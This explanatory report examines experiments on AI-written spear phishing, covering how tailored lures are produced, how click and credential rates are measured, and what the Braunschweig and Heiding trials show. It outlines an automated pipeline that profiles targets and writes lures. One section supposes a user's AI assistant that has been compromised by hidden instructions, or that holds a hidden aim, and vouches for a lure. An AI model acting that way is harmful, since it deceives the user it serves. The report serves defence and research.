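# How easily personalised AI-generated lures deceive people: what the experiments measure

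## What is a personalised lure, and what does it mean to check one?

Phishing is online fraud in which an attacker sends messages while posing as a legitimate sender, such as a bank, an employer or a friend. Each message is a lure, a deceptive request to click a link, log in, pay or disclose something. In generic phishing the attacker sends everyone the same text, while in spear phishing the attacker tailors the message to one recipient, using facts about that person's work, contacts or interests.

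Tailoring a lure takes research and writing, and for a long time a person had to do both. A language model, an AI system that generates text, can now do much of this work. In *Spear Phishing with Large Language Models*, an early demonstration, Hazell (2023) used OpenAI's models to turn the Wikipedia pages of more than 600 British Members of Parliament into individual messages. He never sent them, so the exercise showed that the models could write such messages but didn't test whether anyone would fall for them.

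Spam filters stop many lures. When one gets through, the outcome depends on human verification, in which a person checks whether a message or request is genuine before acting on it.

### An invented case

Joan Pettifer is an invented hydrologist at an invented university. The attack on her follows the procedure in *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*. Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026) tested that procedure on the staff of a real university as part of its official awareness training.

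The attacker starts with only Joan's email address, which her department lists on its website. A program enters the address into a search engine and saves the text of the first few results: her staff page, the programme of a conference where she spoke, and a press release about a groundwater project. A language model picks out the passages about Joan and condenses them into a short profile. Czybik and colleagues found that some profiles combined details about people with similar names, though most were coherent and plausible.

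Next, the model chooses a sender to suit the profile from a set of fictitious ones the researchers had prepared. Each has a name, a job, an address at an outside domain and a theme, such as training courses, research collaboration or conference invitations. For Joan, the model chooses the organiser of a small workshop on groundwater modelling. It then writes an email that greets her by name, refers to her project, invites her to take part and links to a registration page. In the real study, recipients clicked on such emails more than twice as often as on generic ones.

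All the material about Joan was public. Criminals probably do similar research. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) judged in 2025 that attackers were almost certainly already using AI to look into their victims.

Joan reads the email between two meetings. The workshop is in her field, she gets several such invitations a year, and an invitation to a workshop isn't alarming. She can click the link, delete the message, or stop and check it.

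### What the recipient can check

Five things are open to her:

- The sender's address, above all the domain (the part after the @ sign), which should belong to the organisation that supposedly wrote to her.
- The link, meaning the web address that it really opens, which can differ from the text on the screen.
- The wording: spelling, grammar, tone, greeting, threats or time pressure.
- The fit with her current work, and whether she would expect this message from this sender now.
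- Confirmation through a separate channel that the sender does not control, known as an out-of-band check.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a longer list of cues for people who run simulated phishing exercises. The *NIST Phish Scale User Guide* (Dawkins and Jacobs, 2023) names 23 cues in five groups: errors, technical indicators such as a disguised link, visual presentation, language and content, and common tactics such as offers that are too good to be true. The user counts every instance of a cue in an email. A count of up to eight is rated "few", and a lure with few cues is harder to spot.

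The guide combines this count with a score for "premise alignment", which is how closely the email's story matches the recipient's work. The user scores each of five elements with an even number from 0 to 8, adds the first four and subtracts the fifth. Joan's invitation might get 6 for resembling a routine process, 8 for relevance to her job, 6 for matching current events (it is conference season) and 2 for worry about the consequences of not clicking. If she has had some phishing training, that might score 4. The total is 6 + 8 + 6 + 2 − 4 = 18, just enough for the "strong" category, which Dawkins and Jacobs describe as close to spear phishing. An email with few cues and strong alignment is rated "very difficult".

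The scale counts resemblance to a work process both as a cue, which makes the lure easier to detect, and as alignment, which makes it harder to detect. For tailored email, the second effect seems more important, for reasons that emerge when people explain their decisions.

### What fluent, tailored text takes away

Many people rely on wording to spot phishing, but it loses most of its value as a sign when a language model writes the lure. In *Oh, sh*t! I actually opened the document!* (2024), a study of people reading email in virtual-reality headsets, participants found mistakes in grammar and spelling as helpful as the logic of the request. One supposed that hackers do not have good grammar, but hackers who use a language model can write without such mistakes. The NCSC warned in 2024 that attackers could produce lures without the translation, spelling and grammar mistakes that often reveal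 phishing. The FBI's *Criminals Use Generative Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate Financial Fraud* (2024) carries a similar warning. By June 2026 a university's routine security advice, CU Anschutz's *AI-Powered Phishing Threats* (2026), listed bad grammar and spelling among the signs that are no longer reliable.

Two more items on the NIST list, a generic greeting and a missing signature, also disappear because the model has Joan's name and full details for a fictitious sender. A workshop invitation doesn't need a threat either.

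Tailoring makes the fit with current work a misleading cue, because the attacker can write the message to match that work. In *Why People Still Fall for Phishing Emails*, Jayatilaka, Arachchilage and Babar (2024) asked 19 students in Adelaide to play a fictitious member of their university and think aloud as they went through 12 emails. Some believed that an attacker could not know details such as a name or an account number, so they took such details as a sign that an email was genuine. Some also ignored warning signs when they thought they were likely to receive such an email. The study is small and qualitative, so it shows that people reason this way but not how many do. Its findings fit the wider literature, from which *Engineered Persuasion* (2026) concludes that a message's perceived legitimacy depends partly on the information in it, the apparent relationship with the sender and whether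 the request suits workplace norms. When Joan checks whether the invitation matches her work, she is reassured because the attacker wrote it to match.

Checking the sender's domain and the link's destination helps to some extent, because good prose doesn't change either. *Eyes on the Phish(er)* (2024) reports that looking at the sender reduced the likelihood of falling for a phishing email. Yet across that study's four phishing emails, participants said 78 times that they had trusted a message because the sender seemed known or trustworthy. One of the Adelaide students noticed that a sender's domain looked "dodgy" but accepted the email anyway because the display name was PayPal. Only a few students worked out where a link led, and some of those were satisfied to see the company's name anywhere in the web address.

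CU Anschutz advises people to verify that the sender's address matches what they expect. That is good advice for an email from the payroll office, but Joan doesn't know what address to expect for a workshop she has never heard of, and an outside domain is normal for a conference. She may therefore learn very little from the address, even if it hasn't been forged.

Confirming a message through another channel remains the most reliable check, provided that the channel really is separate. Jayatilaka and colleagues found that people who doubted an email often wanted to settle their doubts in unsafe ways, by replying to it, calling the phone number in it, or clicking the link to see what happened. Others chose safer ways, such as logging in to the account directly or visiting the bank. The University of Minnesota's *AI Phishing*, a guide for the public, tells readers never to use the contact information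 in a suspicious message. Joan could ring the main switchboard of the institution that supposedly hosts the workshop. Searching for the workshop online would be a weaker check, because an attacker can also put up a web page for it.

People seem to be good at this kind of check once they start. In Route Fifty's *How to Identify Phishing Emails and Foil Attacks* (2021), the researcher Rick Wash describes interviews in which most people ignored the technical details, either contacted the sender or asked someone for help, and reached the right answer. But these people had already considered that the message might be phishing, and a well-tailored invitation gives Joan little reason to do so.

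### Two early experiments

Researchers measured these failures long before language models could write a convincing email. One experiment from the mid-2000s tested people who were looking for fakes, and another tested people who were not.

In *Why Phishing Works* (2006), Dhamija, Tygar and Hearst asked 22 university staff and students to judge whether websites were real. Nineteen sites counted towards the score. Of these, seven were genuine, nine were copies of real phishing sites, and three were fakes the researchers built using advanced techniques. Participants could click around freely and gave their reasons aloud.

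On average, participants judged 11.6 of the 19 sites correctly, with scores from 6 to 18. Twelve of the sites were fake, so someone who called every site fake would have scored 12, slightly above the average. Suspicion alone did not help much, because participants also suspected genuine sites. For example, 77% rejected a real page from the broker E*Trade.

The most successful fake fooled 20 of the 22 participants. It was a copy of the Bank of the West's home page, at an address with two v's in place of the w. Seventeen participants gave the page's content as a reason for their verdict, and two of them pointed to an animated bear, which they thought would take a lot of effort to copy. One person it fooled was a customer of the bank with expert knowledge of security.

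What people looked at affected their scores. The five participants who judged by the page's content alone got the five lowest scores. Eight also used the address bar, and the remaining nine added security signs such as the "https" prefix or the padlock icon. The man who scored 18 also opened a second browser window, typed in the web addresses by hand and compared the results with the site in front of him, which comes close to an out-of-band check. He had picked up the habit after a relative fell for a PayPal scam.

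The sample is small, the browsers are long obsolete, and the participants judged websites, which a victim sees only after clicking. Dhamija and colleagues also told participants to look for fakes. They argue that this makes the result conservative, since people going about their ordinary business should do worse.

For *Social Phishing* (2005), Jagatic, Johnson and colleagues collected public data from social network sites in April 2005 and worked out who was friends with whom among students aged 18 to 24 at Indiana University. They then sent 487 students an email that appeared to come from a friend, and sent another 94 the same message from an invented stranger with a university address. The link led to a site outside the university that asked for the student's university username and password. The researchers used a stricter test than counting clicks, and recorded a success only if the student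 clicked the link and then entered valid credentials.

| Apparent sender | Students targeted | Gave valid credentials | Share | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A friend | 487 | 349 | 72% | 68–76% |
| A stranger with a university address | 94 | 15 | 16% | 9–23% |

According to Schneier (2007), in *Phishing Studies*, the message consisted of one short phrase and a link. The gap between 16% and 72% therefore comes from the apparent sender rather than the text, and it appeared even among students who were otherwise careful. None of the 17 science students who heard from the stranger gave up a password, but 77 of the 96 whose message appeared to come from a friend did. Although the browser's address bar plainly showed that the site was not the university's, some students logged in repeatedly after a false notice that the server was overloaded.

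The researchers picked students who had disclosed a lot about themselves online, so the 72% is not a rate for the general public. The university address may also have raised the figure for emails from a stranger. People may be reluctant to admit afterwards that they were deceived. The published version of *Social Phishing* describes a blog where participants could comment anonymously. It drew 440 posts in three days, and no one admitted in them to having fallen for the email.

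Joan's invitation falls between the two conditions because the organiser is a stranger who seems to know her work. Only experiments with tailored text can show whether the rate for such messages is closer to the 16% or the 72%.

### An outside email and a trusted assistant

In all of these studies a person inspects something that arrives from outside, but Joan could also hear about the invitation from her own AI assistant. Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Ability to Automate*, point out that Google increasingly integrates its Gemini assistant into Search, Gmail and Android, where people already do their daily work. Suppose Joan has given an assistant access to her inbox and calendar, and it tells her that the workshop looks genuine, fits her schedule and closes registration today.

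She can no longer use most of her checks. There is no sender's address to examine, because she opened the assistant herself. Its wording is always fluent, so she can't look for clumsy phrasing. A good fit with her work doesn't show that the link is genuine, because the assistant can read her calendar. If she has asked it to register her, it may open the link without her ever seeing it.

The report might be mistaken. It might also mislead Joan because the assistant is compromised, meaning that an outsider has turned it against her, for example through instructions hidden in a document it reads. Or the assistant may have a hidden aim, a goal that its operator or designer gave it and that she doesn't know about. Joan checks the email herself, but with the assistant she has delegated part of the checking along with the work, so the failure rates from one situation need not hold in the other.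 Calling the host institution would help her in both, as long as she finds the number without the assistant's help.

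## How is it measured whether people are deceived?

In the Indiana experiment, a student counted as deceived only after entering a working password. Most organisations that send simulated lures to their own staff use a looser test. Dawkins and Jacobs describe the two usual measures as the click rate (the share of recipients who click) and the reporting rate (the share who report the email to the organisation). The same email can look harmless by one measure and dangerous by another, so a percentage is hard to interpret without knowing what the researchers counted and what they divided it by.

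### From delivery to report

A lure can have five outcomes:

- Delivery: the message reaches the inbox. A spam filter may stop it first, or the address may no longer exist.
- Opening: the sender usually detects this with a tracking pixel, a tiny image that the email program fetches from the sender's server. A program that blocks images hides real openings, and one that fetches images in advance adds false ones.
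- Click: the recipient follows the link.
- Credentials: the recipient types a username and password into the page behind the link.
- Report: the recipient tells the security team. This can happen at any point, including after a click.

Suppose a hospital sends one invented lure to 1,000 staff and another to a different 1,000.

| | Lure A | Lure B |
|---|---|---|
| Sent | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Delivered | 800 | 800 |
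| Opened | 500 | 300 |
| Clicked | 100 | 60 |
| Entered credentials | 30 | 36 |
| Reported | 80 | 20 |

Lure A's click rate is 10% of emails sent, 12.5% of emails delivered or 20% of emails opened. The rate per email sent measures the filter and the staff together, while the rate per email delivered comes closer to measuring the staff alone. Both lures got clicks from 20% of the people who opened them, so lure A got more clicks only because more people opened it. But lure B stole passwords from 4.5% of the people it reached, compared with 3.75% for lure A. Lure B also drew a quarter as many reports as lure A, so the security team would have had less warning.

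Many people who click a phishing link don't go on to enter their credentials, and the share who do varies between exercises. Steves, Greene and Theofanos (2019), in *A Phish Scale*, describe an exercise at NIST in which 5,024 employees received a false warning about their security tokens. 439 employees clicked (8.7%), and 107 went on to enter data, which is 24.4% of those who clicked and 2.1% of all recipients. Steves and colleagues think the request for credentials aroused suspicion because NIST's yearly training emphasises not sharing them. The security company NCC Group found a higher share in data from over 1,300 simulated campaigns, where about half of those who clicked were likely to enter credentials. In a simulation with 430 participants, Pavlica (2025) found that 46% clicked and 25% entered credentials, also about half of those who clicked.

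Whether a click is harmful in itself depends on the attack. If the attacker wants a password, someone who clicks but leaves the page without entering one has lost little. But an attacker can also exploit a flaw in the browser or send a malicious file, and then the victim has no second chance to notice the fraud.

A report of a lure is more useful the sooner it arrives. Rozema and Davis (2025), in *Anti-Phishing Training (Still) Does Not Work*, sent simulated lures to 12,511 employees of an American financial technology firm and compared the time of the first report with the time of the first click. Of 17 lures that were both reported and clicked, nine were reported first. The median report arrived 21 minutes after the lure was sent, soon enough to protect some colleagues who had not yet clicked.

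### The 2.47 million simulated attacks

Townsend's article *Phishing Research Challenges Conventional Security Awareness Testing* (September 2026) reported on an analysis of 2.47 million simulated attacks. Its main argument was that organisations should count leaked credentials and reports as well as clicks. The analysis comes from *The Phishing Behaviour Report 2026* (2026) by Pistachio, a company that sells phishing simulations.

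The headline number of 2,473,158 simulations covers everything Pistachio sent to 1,288 organisations over 12 months. But the findings rest on the 648 organisations with a complete record, which had 123,692 users, according to *New report*, the company's announcement of the study. The analysis of change over time is smaller still, covering 354,962 simulations, about a seventh of the headline number, according to *Companies may be measuring phishing resilience the wrong way* (Pogorelec, 2026).

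Clicks and leaks (cases where people gave up their credentials) both rose until the sixth month of the programme. By the twelfth month, clicks had fallen by 27% from that peak and leaks by 41%. If both rates use the same denominator, the share of clickers who gave up their credentials fell by about 19% (0.59 ÷ 0.73 = 0.81). The click rate alone would not have shown that change, which is a good reason to count leaks as well.

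The evidence that people became more vigilant is weaker. Pistachio emphasises that by the end users reported lures nearly twice as often as they clicked on them, and Pogorelec gives the ratio of reports to clicks as 1.3 at three months and 1.8 at twelve. But reports fell by 19% after the sixth month, so the ratio rose over that period only because clicks fell faster.

The comparison also starts from the worst month, and the groups at each stage only partly overlap. Users received an average of 3.5 simulations each at the six-month stage and 2.8 at twelve months, so any per-person figure would tend to fall even if nobody's behaviour changed. The reported comparison has no untrained group either. The study is therefore better evidence for measuring several outcomes than for the benefits of the programme.

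The study's yearly totals are also not directly comparable with click rates for single emails. Over the year, 30.27% of users in technical development clicked at least once, but someone with a steady 3% chance of clicking on any one lure has a 31% chance of clicking at least once in twelve (1 − 0.97¹² = 0.31). For single emails, the study's more informative figure is the 1.57% of users who leaked credentials on their first simulation.

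### Field experiments, surveys and sorting tasks

In a field experiment, researchers send lures to people's ordinary inboxes without saying which messages are tests, as Czybik and colleagues did at their university. This design comes closest to an attack because people are doing their real jobs and have real accounts to lose. It is less useful for learning why someone clicked. Reithmaier, Thiel and colleagues, who present the research tool PhishyMailbox, point out that large campaigns support only limited conclusions about individual and contextual influences. Field experiments also usually record only responses to lures, so they can't show how many genuine messages the same people would have rejected.

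In a disclosed survey, participants know that the study concerns phishing and say what they would do with a message. In a laboratory sorting task, participants classify each email in a mixture of lures and genuine emails. For example, *Phishing vulnerability compounded by older age, apolipoprotein E e4 genotype* used a ten-minute test with 40 emails. Participants knew that some were phishing and rated each from "definitely safe" to "definitely suspicious". They had up to 120 seconds per email, which is longer than most people spend thinking about an ordinary one.

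People who do well on such a task may not be safer on their own computers. Canfield, Davis and colleagues (2017), in *Replication*, gave a sorting task to people who had already agreed to let researchers monitor their computers. Scores on the task did not predict whether those computers held malicious software or files. In a later analysis of the same people, *Better Beware*, Canfield, Fischhoff and Davis (2019) found one weak link. Participants whose confidence better separated their right answers from their wrong ones were less likely to have malicious files. But only 9 of the 98 participants had no such files, so the comparison group was small.

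How researchers set up a study can push its result up or down:

Briefing participants lowers the click rate, because people who expect lures look harder for them. The firm that Rozema and Davis studied tells new staff that simulations are a condition of employment. This notice probably lowers the click rate somewhat, but the measured rate still applies to firms that give their staff the same notice.

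**Consent** has the same effect if it reveals the purpose of the study. Volunteers who agree only to receive emails for vaguely described research may click more, since they expect messages from strangers and assume the researchers mean no harm. People who volunteer may also differ from those who don't, which could bias the result either way.

Switching off the spam filter raises the success rate per email sent, because in a real attack the filter would block some of the emails. It has much less effect on the success rate per email delivered, which is the better measure of how well people verify emails.

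**Automatic clicks** raise the click rate. Security software and browser extensions may open links to scan them, and the tracking system then records a click that no person made. Rozema and Davis could not rule this out in their data.

Automatic clicks also make the difference in effectiveness between two lures look smaller than it is. Suppose people click on 10% of tailored emails and 5% of generic ones, and software adds four percentage points to each. The recorded rates would be 14% and 9%, so the tailored emails would seem only about one and a half times as effective as the generic ones, instead of twice as effective. Counting how many people enter their credentials avoids most of the problem, because a scanner that opens a link doesn't normally type in a password.

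Reporting rates, by contrast, tend to undercount the people who recognise a lure. Some employees ring the help desk instead of pressing the official button, so the simulation platform never records their report. CREST's *Phishing your staff*, a guide to simulated phishing, warns that fear of punishment can also stop people from reporting incidents.

### Why difficulty has to be part of the result

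Even two flawless field experiments can't be compared on click rates alone if one used harder lures. The NIST Phish Scale addresses this by grading each lure's difficulty. Dawkins and Jacobs derive the grade from the cue count and the premise alignment as follows:

| Cues in the email | Strong alignment (18 or more) | Medium alignment (11–17) | Weak alignment (10 or less) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few (1–8) | Very difficult | Very difficult | Moderately difficult |
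| Some (9–14) | Very difficult | Moderately difficult | Moderately to least difficult |
| Many (15 or more) | Moderately difficult | Moderately difficult | Least difficult |

Alignment, or how closely an email fits the recipient's work, affects the difficulty rating more than the number of cues does. An email full of mistakes still rates as moderately difficult to detect if its alignment is high.

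Steves and colleagues first applied the scale to seven exercises at NIST. The three lures rated "very difficult" had click rates of 20.5%, 43.8% and 49.3%, while the other four ranged from 8.7% to 11.6%. The most successful lure was a message about workplace safety that appeared to come from NIST's director, and it went to a department responsible for safety. However, the ratings match the click rates partly because the researchers used those same rates to decide where "few" cues ended and "some" began. Five of the seven exercises also had only about 70 recipients each.

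Rozema and Davis ran a stronger test. Security staff at the firm rated the difficulty of 19 lures, and the researchers then randomly assigned one to each employee. Click rates were 7.0% for easy lures, 8.7% for medium ones and 15.0% for hard ones. Difficulty explained less than 1% of the variation between individuals, so the scale is a poor predictor of whether a particular person will click, but it can predict the average click rate for a large group.

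A firm could therefore change its click rate by changing the difficulty of its lures, even if its staff were as easy to deceive as before. At the rates Rozema and Davis found, a campaign with 80% easy and 20% hard lures would produce a click rate of 8.6%. With the proportions reversed, the rate would be 13.4%. A manager who has to show progress could lower the rate by choosing easier lures. Repeating similar lures also lowers it, because staff learn to recognise the exercise.

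The scale makes comparisons fairer, but they are still imperfect. It counts every cue equally, although one strange web address may matter more than several small errors, and someone has to judge how relevant the story is to the audience. It is even harder to apply to tailored lures, because it rates one email for a whole group, while a language model may write a different email for every recipient. The safest way to compare different kinds of lure is to send them to randomly chosen members of the same workforce at the same time.

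### Ability and suspicion

A person can catch more lures either by getting better at recognising them or by distrusting everything. To tell these apart, a study needs genuine emails as well as lures. Signal detection theory, a standard method for analysing decisions under uncertainty, starts from two proportions:

- *H*, the hit rate: the share of lures that the person flags as suspicious.
- *F*, the false-alarm rate: the share of genuine messages that the person flags.

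The theory supposes that every email gives its reader some feeling of suspicion. For genuine emails these feelings form a bell curve, and for lures they form a second bell curve of the same width, shifted towards greater suspicion. The reader flags any email that exceeds a personal threshold. Sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "d prime", is the distance between the two curves. Response bias, written *c*, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between them:

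d′ = z(*H*) − z(*F*)

*c* = −½ × [z(*H*) + z(*F*)]

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve. It is 0 for 50%, positive for larger proportions and negative for smaller ones. Someone who flags lures and genuine emails equally often has a d′ of 0, however many lures they catch. A negative *c* means that someone is inclined to flag messages, and a positive *c* means that they are inclined to accept them.

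A hypothetical employee flags 80% of lures and 20% of genuine mail before a training course, and 90% of lures and 35% of genuine mail after it.

| | *H* | *F* | z(*H*) | z(*F*) | d′ | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 80% | 20% | 0.84 | −0.84 | 1.68 | 0.00 |
| After training | 90% | 35% | 1.28 | −0.39 | 1.67 | −0.45 |

He has become more suspicious, but his sensitivity hasn't changed. In a field experiment that sent him only lures, he would now miss half as many, and the course would look like a success. If he had flagged 90% of lures while still flagging only 20% of genuine mail, his d′ would have risen to 2.12, a real improvement in his ability to tell the two apart.

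Canfield, Fischhoff and Davis (2016) applied this method in two online experiments, reported in *Quantifying Phishing Susceptibility for Detection and Behavior Decisions*. In the first, 152 people read a short cartoon about spotting phishing, then checked email on behalf of a fictitious office worker. Each saw 19 lures and 19 genuine messages, and was asked of every message whether it was phishing and what they would do with it. In the second experiment, each participant answered only one of the two questions.

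People in the first experiment recognised 56% of the lures and 77% of the genuine emails, according to the later account in *Better Beware*. These averages give a d′ of about 0.9, roughly half the invented employee's, and a *c* of about 0.3, which indicates a leaning towards accepting messages. Participants were more cautious in their actions than in their judgements. They left about three-quarters of the phishing links unclicked, according to *Gone phishin'* (2016), Carnegie Mellon University's summary of the research. The same emails would therefore give a failure rate of about 44% in a study that asked people to judge them and about 25% in one that asked about actions.

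Results varied widely between lures, which the averages don't show. Across this experiment and the later one with monitored computers, the share of people who recognised a given lure ranged from 15% to 85%, yet average confidence stayed between 80% and 90% for nearly every email. When participants were 90–99% sure of their verdict on a lure, they were right only 56% of the time, so feeling sure was a poor reason to skip a check.

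Making people more suspicious may be worthwhile even if they get no better at spotting lures. Canfield and Fischhoff (2018), in *Setting Priorities in Behavioral Interventions*, conclude that changing response bias brings a greater net benefit than raising sensitivity. The reason is that a successful lure can do serious damage, whereas a false alarm may take only a minute to check. How many false alarms a person faces depends on how common lures are.

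### When lures are rare

Half of the emails in the Carnegie Mellon task were lures. Canfield and colleagues acknowledge that the share in real inboxes is below 1%, and chose the higher rate to keep the task short. Suppose the invented employee receives 10,000 emails, of which 100 are lures. Before training he flags 80 lures and 1,980 genuine messages, so about one flagged message in 26 is a lure. After training he flags 90 lures and 3,465 genuine messages, so about one in 40 is a lure. He catches ten more lures but raises 1,485 more false alarms, nearly 150 for each extra lure. That could be worthwhile if each false alarm takes a few seconds to clear up, but not if he ignores an invoice or a patient's letter.

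The rarity of lures may also change how people judge emails. Steves and colleagues describe a "prevalence paradox" from earlier research, in which people see fewer lures as filters improve and, with less practice, may become more vulnerable to those that get through. They contrast this with experiments on other kinds of judgement, in which people broadened their idea of a threat as threats became rarer. For instance, when threatening faces became scarce, participants began to see neutral ones as threatening. If the same happened with email, people would raise more false alarms rather than miss more lures.

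The 2016 experiments can't show which of these views is right, because lures were equally common for every participant. Canfield, Fischhoff and Davis did vary whether they told participants how common the lures were, but this made no clear difference. If rarity only makes people readier to accept messages, a d′ measured in the laboratory could still hold in a real inbox, although people would catch a smaller share of the lures. If rarity also makes people worse at telling lures from genuine mail, the laboratory figures for both d′ and the share of lures caught are too high.

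## How much more often do people click when a language model tailors the email?

Czybik and colleagues ran the largest experiment on this question, at the Technical University of Braunschweig in Germany. The invented attack on Joan Pettifer is modelled on it. They report that tailoring by a language model "almost triples" the click rate, but in their detailed counts, tailored emails drew only about 1.8 times as many clicks as generic ones among comparable people.

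### The Braunschweig experiment

The experiment covered 7,741 employees, including researchers, administrators, technicians and working students. A web search on their email addresses found public information about 4,010 of them (52%). It found none about the other 3,731, so they could receive only generic emails.

Each employee got one email, of one of four kinds:

- Tailored by a model: 3,310 people received an email that a program researched and wrote for them under the name of a fictitious sender, as in Joan's case.
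- Tailored by hand: a senior researcher with expertise in phishing wrote to 100 people, spending five minutes on each person's web pages and two minutes on the email. The fictitious senders were the same.
- Generic, by a model: 2,165 people received an invitation to a survey about the university's internal communication. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, wrote it.
- Generic, by hand: 2,166 people received a password-reset notice for the university's file-sharing service. The researchers adapted it from earlier training exercises.

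A week before the first email, all participants heard that a phishing exercise was coming. The announcement linked to training material and asked them to delete anything suspicious without clicking, even if they thought it was part of the exercise. The emails then arrived during working hours over two weeks, from a server the researchers had exempted from the spam filter. The link opened a page of advice rather than a login form, so the experiment measured only clicks, not how many people would have entered a password.

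| Kind of email | Sent | Delivered | Clicked | Clicks per email delivered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tailored by a model | 3,310 | 3,177 | 330 | 10.4% |
| Tailored by hand | 100 | 99 | 24 | 24.2% |
| Generic, by a model | 2,165 | 1,735 | 65 | 3.7% |
| Generic, by hand | 2,166 | 1,918 | 79 | 4.1% |

Czybik and colleagues report a click rate of 10.0% for the emails tailored by a model, but they divided those clicks by emails sent, while for the other three kinds they divided by emails delivered. Dividing by emails delivered gives 10.4% for the tailored emails.

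In the Indiana experiment, 72% of students gave their passwords to an apparent friend and 16% to a stranger. The well-informed strangers in Braunschweig succeeded less often than either, but the Indiana stranger had a university address and nobody had warned the Indiana students.

### Does tailoring almost triple the click rate?

The generic emails had a combined click rate of 3.9%, so the 10.4% rate for emails the model tailored is about 2.6 times as high. Czybik and colleagues report a factor of 2.74, but this matches the counts only if the tailored emails include those written by hand, so it overstates the effect of the model's tailoring alone.

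A more serious problem is that the two kinds of email went to different people. Tailored emails went only to people who had public information about them, while 85% of the delivered generic emails went to people who had none. If people with a web presence are more likely to click on any email, the difference in click rates is at least partly due to who received the emails rather than to the tailoring.

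People with public information about them seem to click more. On the same generic emails, their click rate was 5.9%, compared with 3.6% for people without. The experiment doesn't show why, but people who appear on staff pages and conference programmes may use their university email more. That would raise their click rate, because emails sent to mailboxes that nobody reads still count as delivered.

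Fortunately, the researchers planned for this. They randomly picked 600 of the people with public information and sent them generic emails instead of tailored ones. These people are the right comparison group, and an appendix to the paper lists their clicks:

| People with public information | Delivered | Clicked | Click rate | Advantage of model-tailored email |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tailored by a model | 3,177 | 330 | 10.4% | |
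| Generic, by a model | 264 | 18 | 6.8% | 1.5 times |
| Generic, by hand | 283 | 14 | 4.9% | 2.1 times |
| Both generic kinds together | 547 | 32 | 5.9% | 1.8 times |

The like-for-like gain is therefore about 1.8-fold, or between four and five extra clicks per hundred emails. This estimate is uncertain because the comparison group produced only 32 clicks. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 1.25 to 2.5, which excludes both no gain and a threefold gain. The 1.8-fold figure is an average, and the advantage almost disappeared among the third of people with the most public information.

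The comparison with generic emails written by a model is the weakest. Its interval runs from just under 1 to about 2.4, so the difference could be due to chance. It is also the closest the experiment comes to testing tailoring alone, because models wrote both sets of emails. However, GPT-4o wrote the generic email, while much smaller models wrote the tailored ones.

The emails also differed in subject: the tailored ones were mostly about conferences, collaborations and seminars, and the generic ones were one survey and one password reset. With only one generic email of each kind, the result depends heavily on which ones the researchers chose. At the firm that Rozema and Davis studied, hard generic lures drew more than twice as many clicks as easy ones, a larger difference than between tailored and generic emails in Braunschweig. The password notice may have been an easy lure, since it resembled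 those in earlier exercises. The training material that staff had just received may also have helped them more with a password notice than with a conference invitation.

Whether choosing the subject should count as tailoring depends on the question. It should count for a security team that wants to know what an attacker gains by switching from a mass email to a program like this one, because the program chooses a subject to suit each person. A psychologist who wants to know whether personal details make people less careful would need to compare two emails on the same subject, one with the details and one without, and the Braunschweig experiment doesn't include that comparison.

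Earlier exercises at the same university offer a rough check on the comparison group. In 2024 the university sent two generic password lures, one to academic staff (5.3% clicked) and one to other staff (7.0%). The combined click rate was 6.0% of emails delivered, almost the same as the comparison group's 5.9%.

### The same information in expert hands

Of the 99 people who received an email that the researcher wrote by hand, 24 clicked. That rate of 24% is 2.3 times the rate for the model's emails and about four times the rate for generic ones. The 95% interval is wide, from 17% to 34%, but all of it lies above the model's rate. The comparison is fair because the researchers chose these recipients at random from the people with public information.

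The researcher wrote a much more persuasive email from the same online information, so the model made poorer use of it. That isn't surprising, because Czybik and colleagues used small, openly available models with 3 to 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). They chose models they could run on their own computers because they wanted to imitate an attacker who avoids commercial services to stay hidden, and had to keep the employees' data private. ChatGPT produced better profiles when they tried it on a few people who had consented.

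The paper treats 24.2% as an upper bound on what more advanced models might achieve. That seems too confident, because the figure comes from one person spending seven minutes on each email, and nothing in the experiment suggests that a better writer, human or AI, couldn't beat it.

### A smaller trial with a rate of 54%

Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024) reported much higher numbers in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*. They recruited 101 people through flyers on university campuses and messages to university email groups, and offered each a $5 gift card or a donation. Participants stated their university and field of work when they signed up. The researchers told them to expect targeted marketing emails, but didn't mention phishing or say they would track clicks.

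The researchers then divided the participants at random into four groups. The control group received an email about a research workshop, adapted from real spam. A second group received an email written by human experts, and a third received emails from an automated tool. The tool used GPT-4o to research each person and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write a message about that person's own projects and interests. The fourth group received emails from the same tool, but the researchers could correct them before sending.

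| Email | Click rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Control (adapted spam) | 12% | 4–29% |
| Human experts | 54% | 35–72% |
| Model alone | 54% | 35–71% |
| Model with human corrections | 56% | 37–73% |

With only about 25 people in each group, a single click changes a rate by four percentage points. The gap between the model's emails and the control email is still too large to be plausibly due to chance. It is much less certain that the model matched the experts. Both had a click rate of 54%, but the data are compatible with a true difference of more than 25 points in either direction.

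The trial also provides little evidence about tailoring itself, because everyone in the expert group received the same email. It offered a place in a cross-disciplinary research project, supposedly run by an esteemed researcher at a top university, with a deadline and a limited number of places. In the 2026 journal version, *Evaluating large language models' ability to automate spear phishing*, Heiding, Lermen and colleagues call this email "semi-personalized" because it was aimed at students and researchers in general. It did as well as emails that discussed each person's own work. The control email advertised a workshop that cost money. Much of the rise from 12% to 54% could therefore come from a more attractive offer and better writing.

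In 11 of the expert group's 24 emails, a formatting error turned the last 25 words into one large link. Eight of those 11 recipients clicked, compared with five of the 13 (38%) who received the email as intended. The numbers are too small to establish that the error mattered, but in a group of 24, a few clicks more or fewer would noticeably change the overall rate of 54%.

Some evidence suggests that people noticed the tailoring. When participants explained their decisions, about 40% of those who had received the model's emails said the personal content made them trust the message, compared with about 20% of the expert group and nobody in the control group.

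### How 54% and 10% can both be right

The two trials put people in nearly opposite situations. In Braunschweig, staff had just been told to expect fake emails and to delete anything suspicious. The volunteers in the smaller trial expected emails based on what they had told the researchers about themselves, so a message about their field matched their expectations. One volunteer reported applying for similar research programmes at the time.

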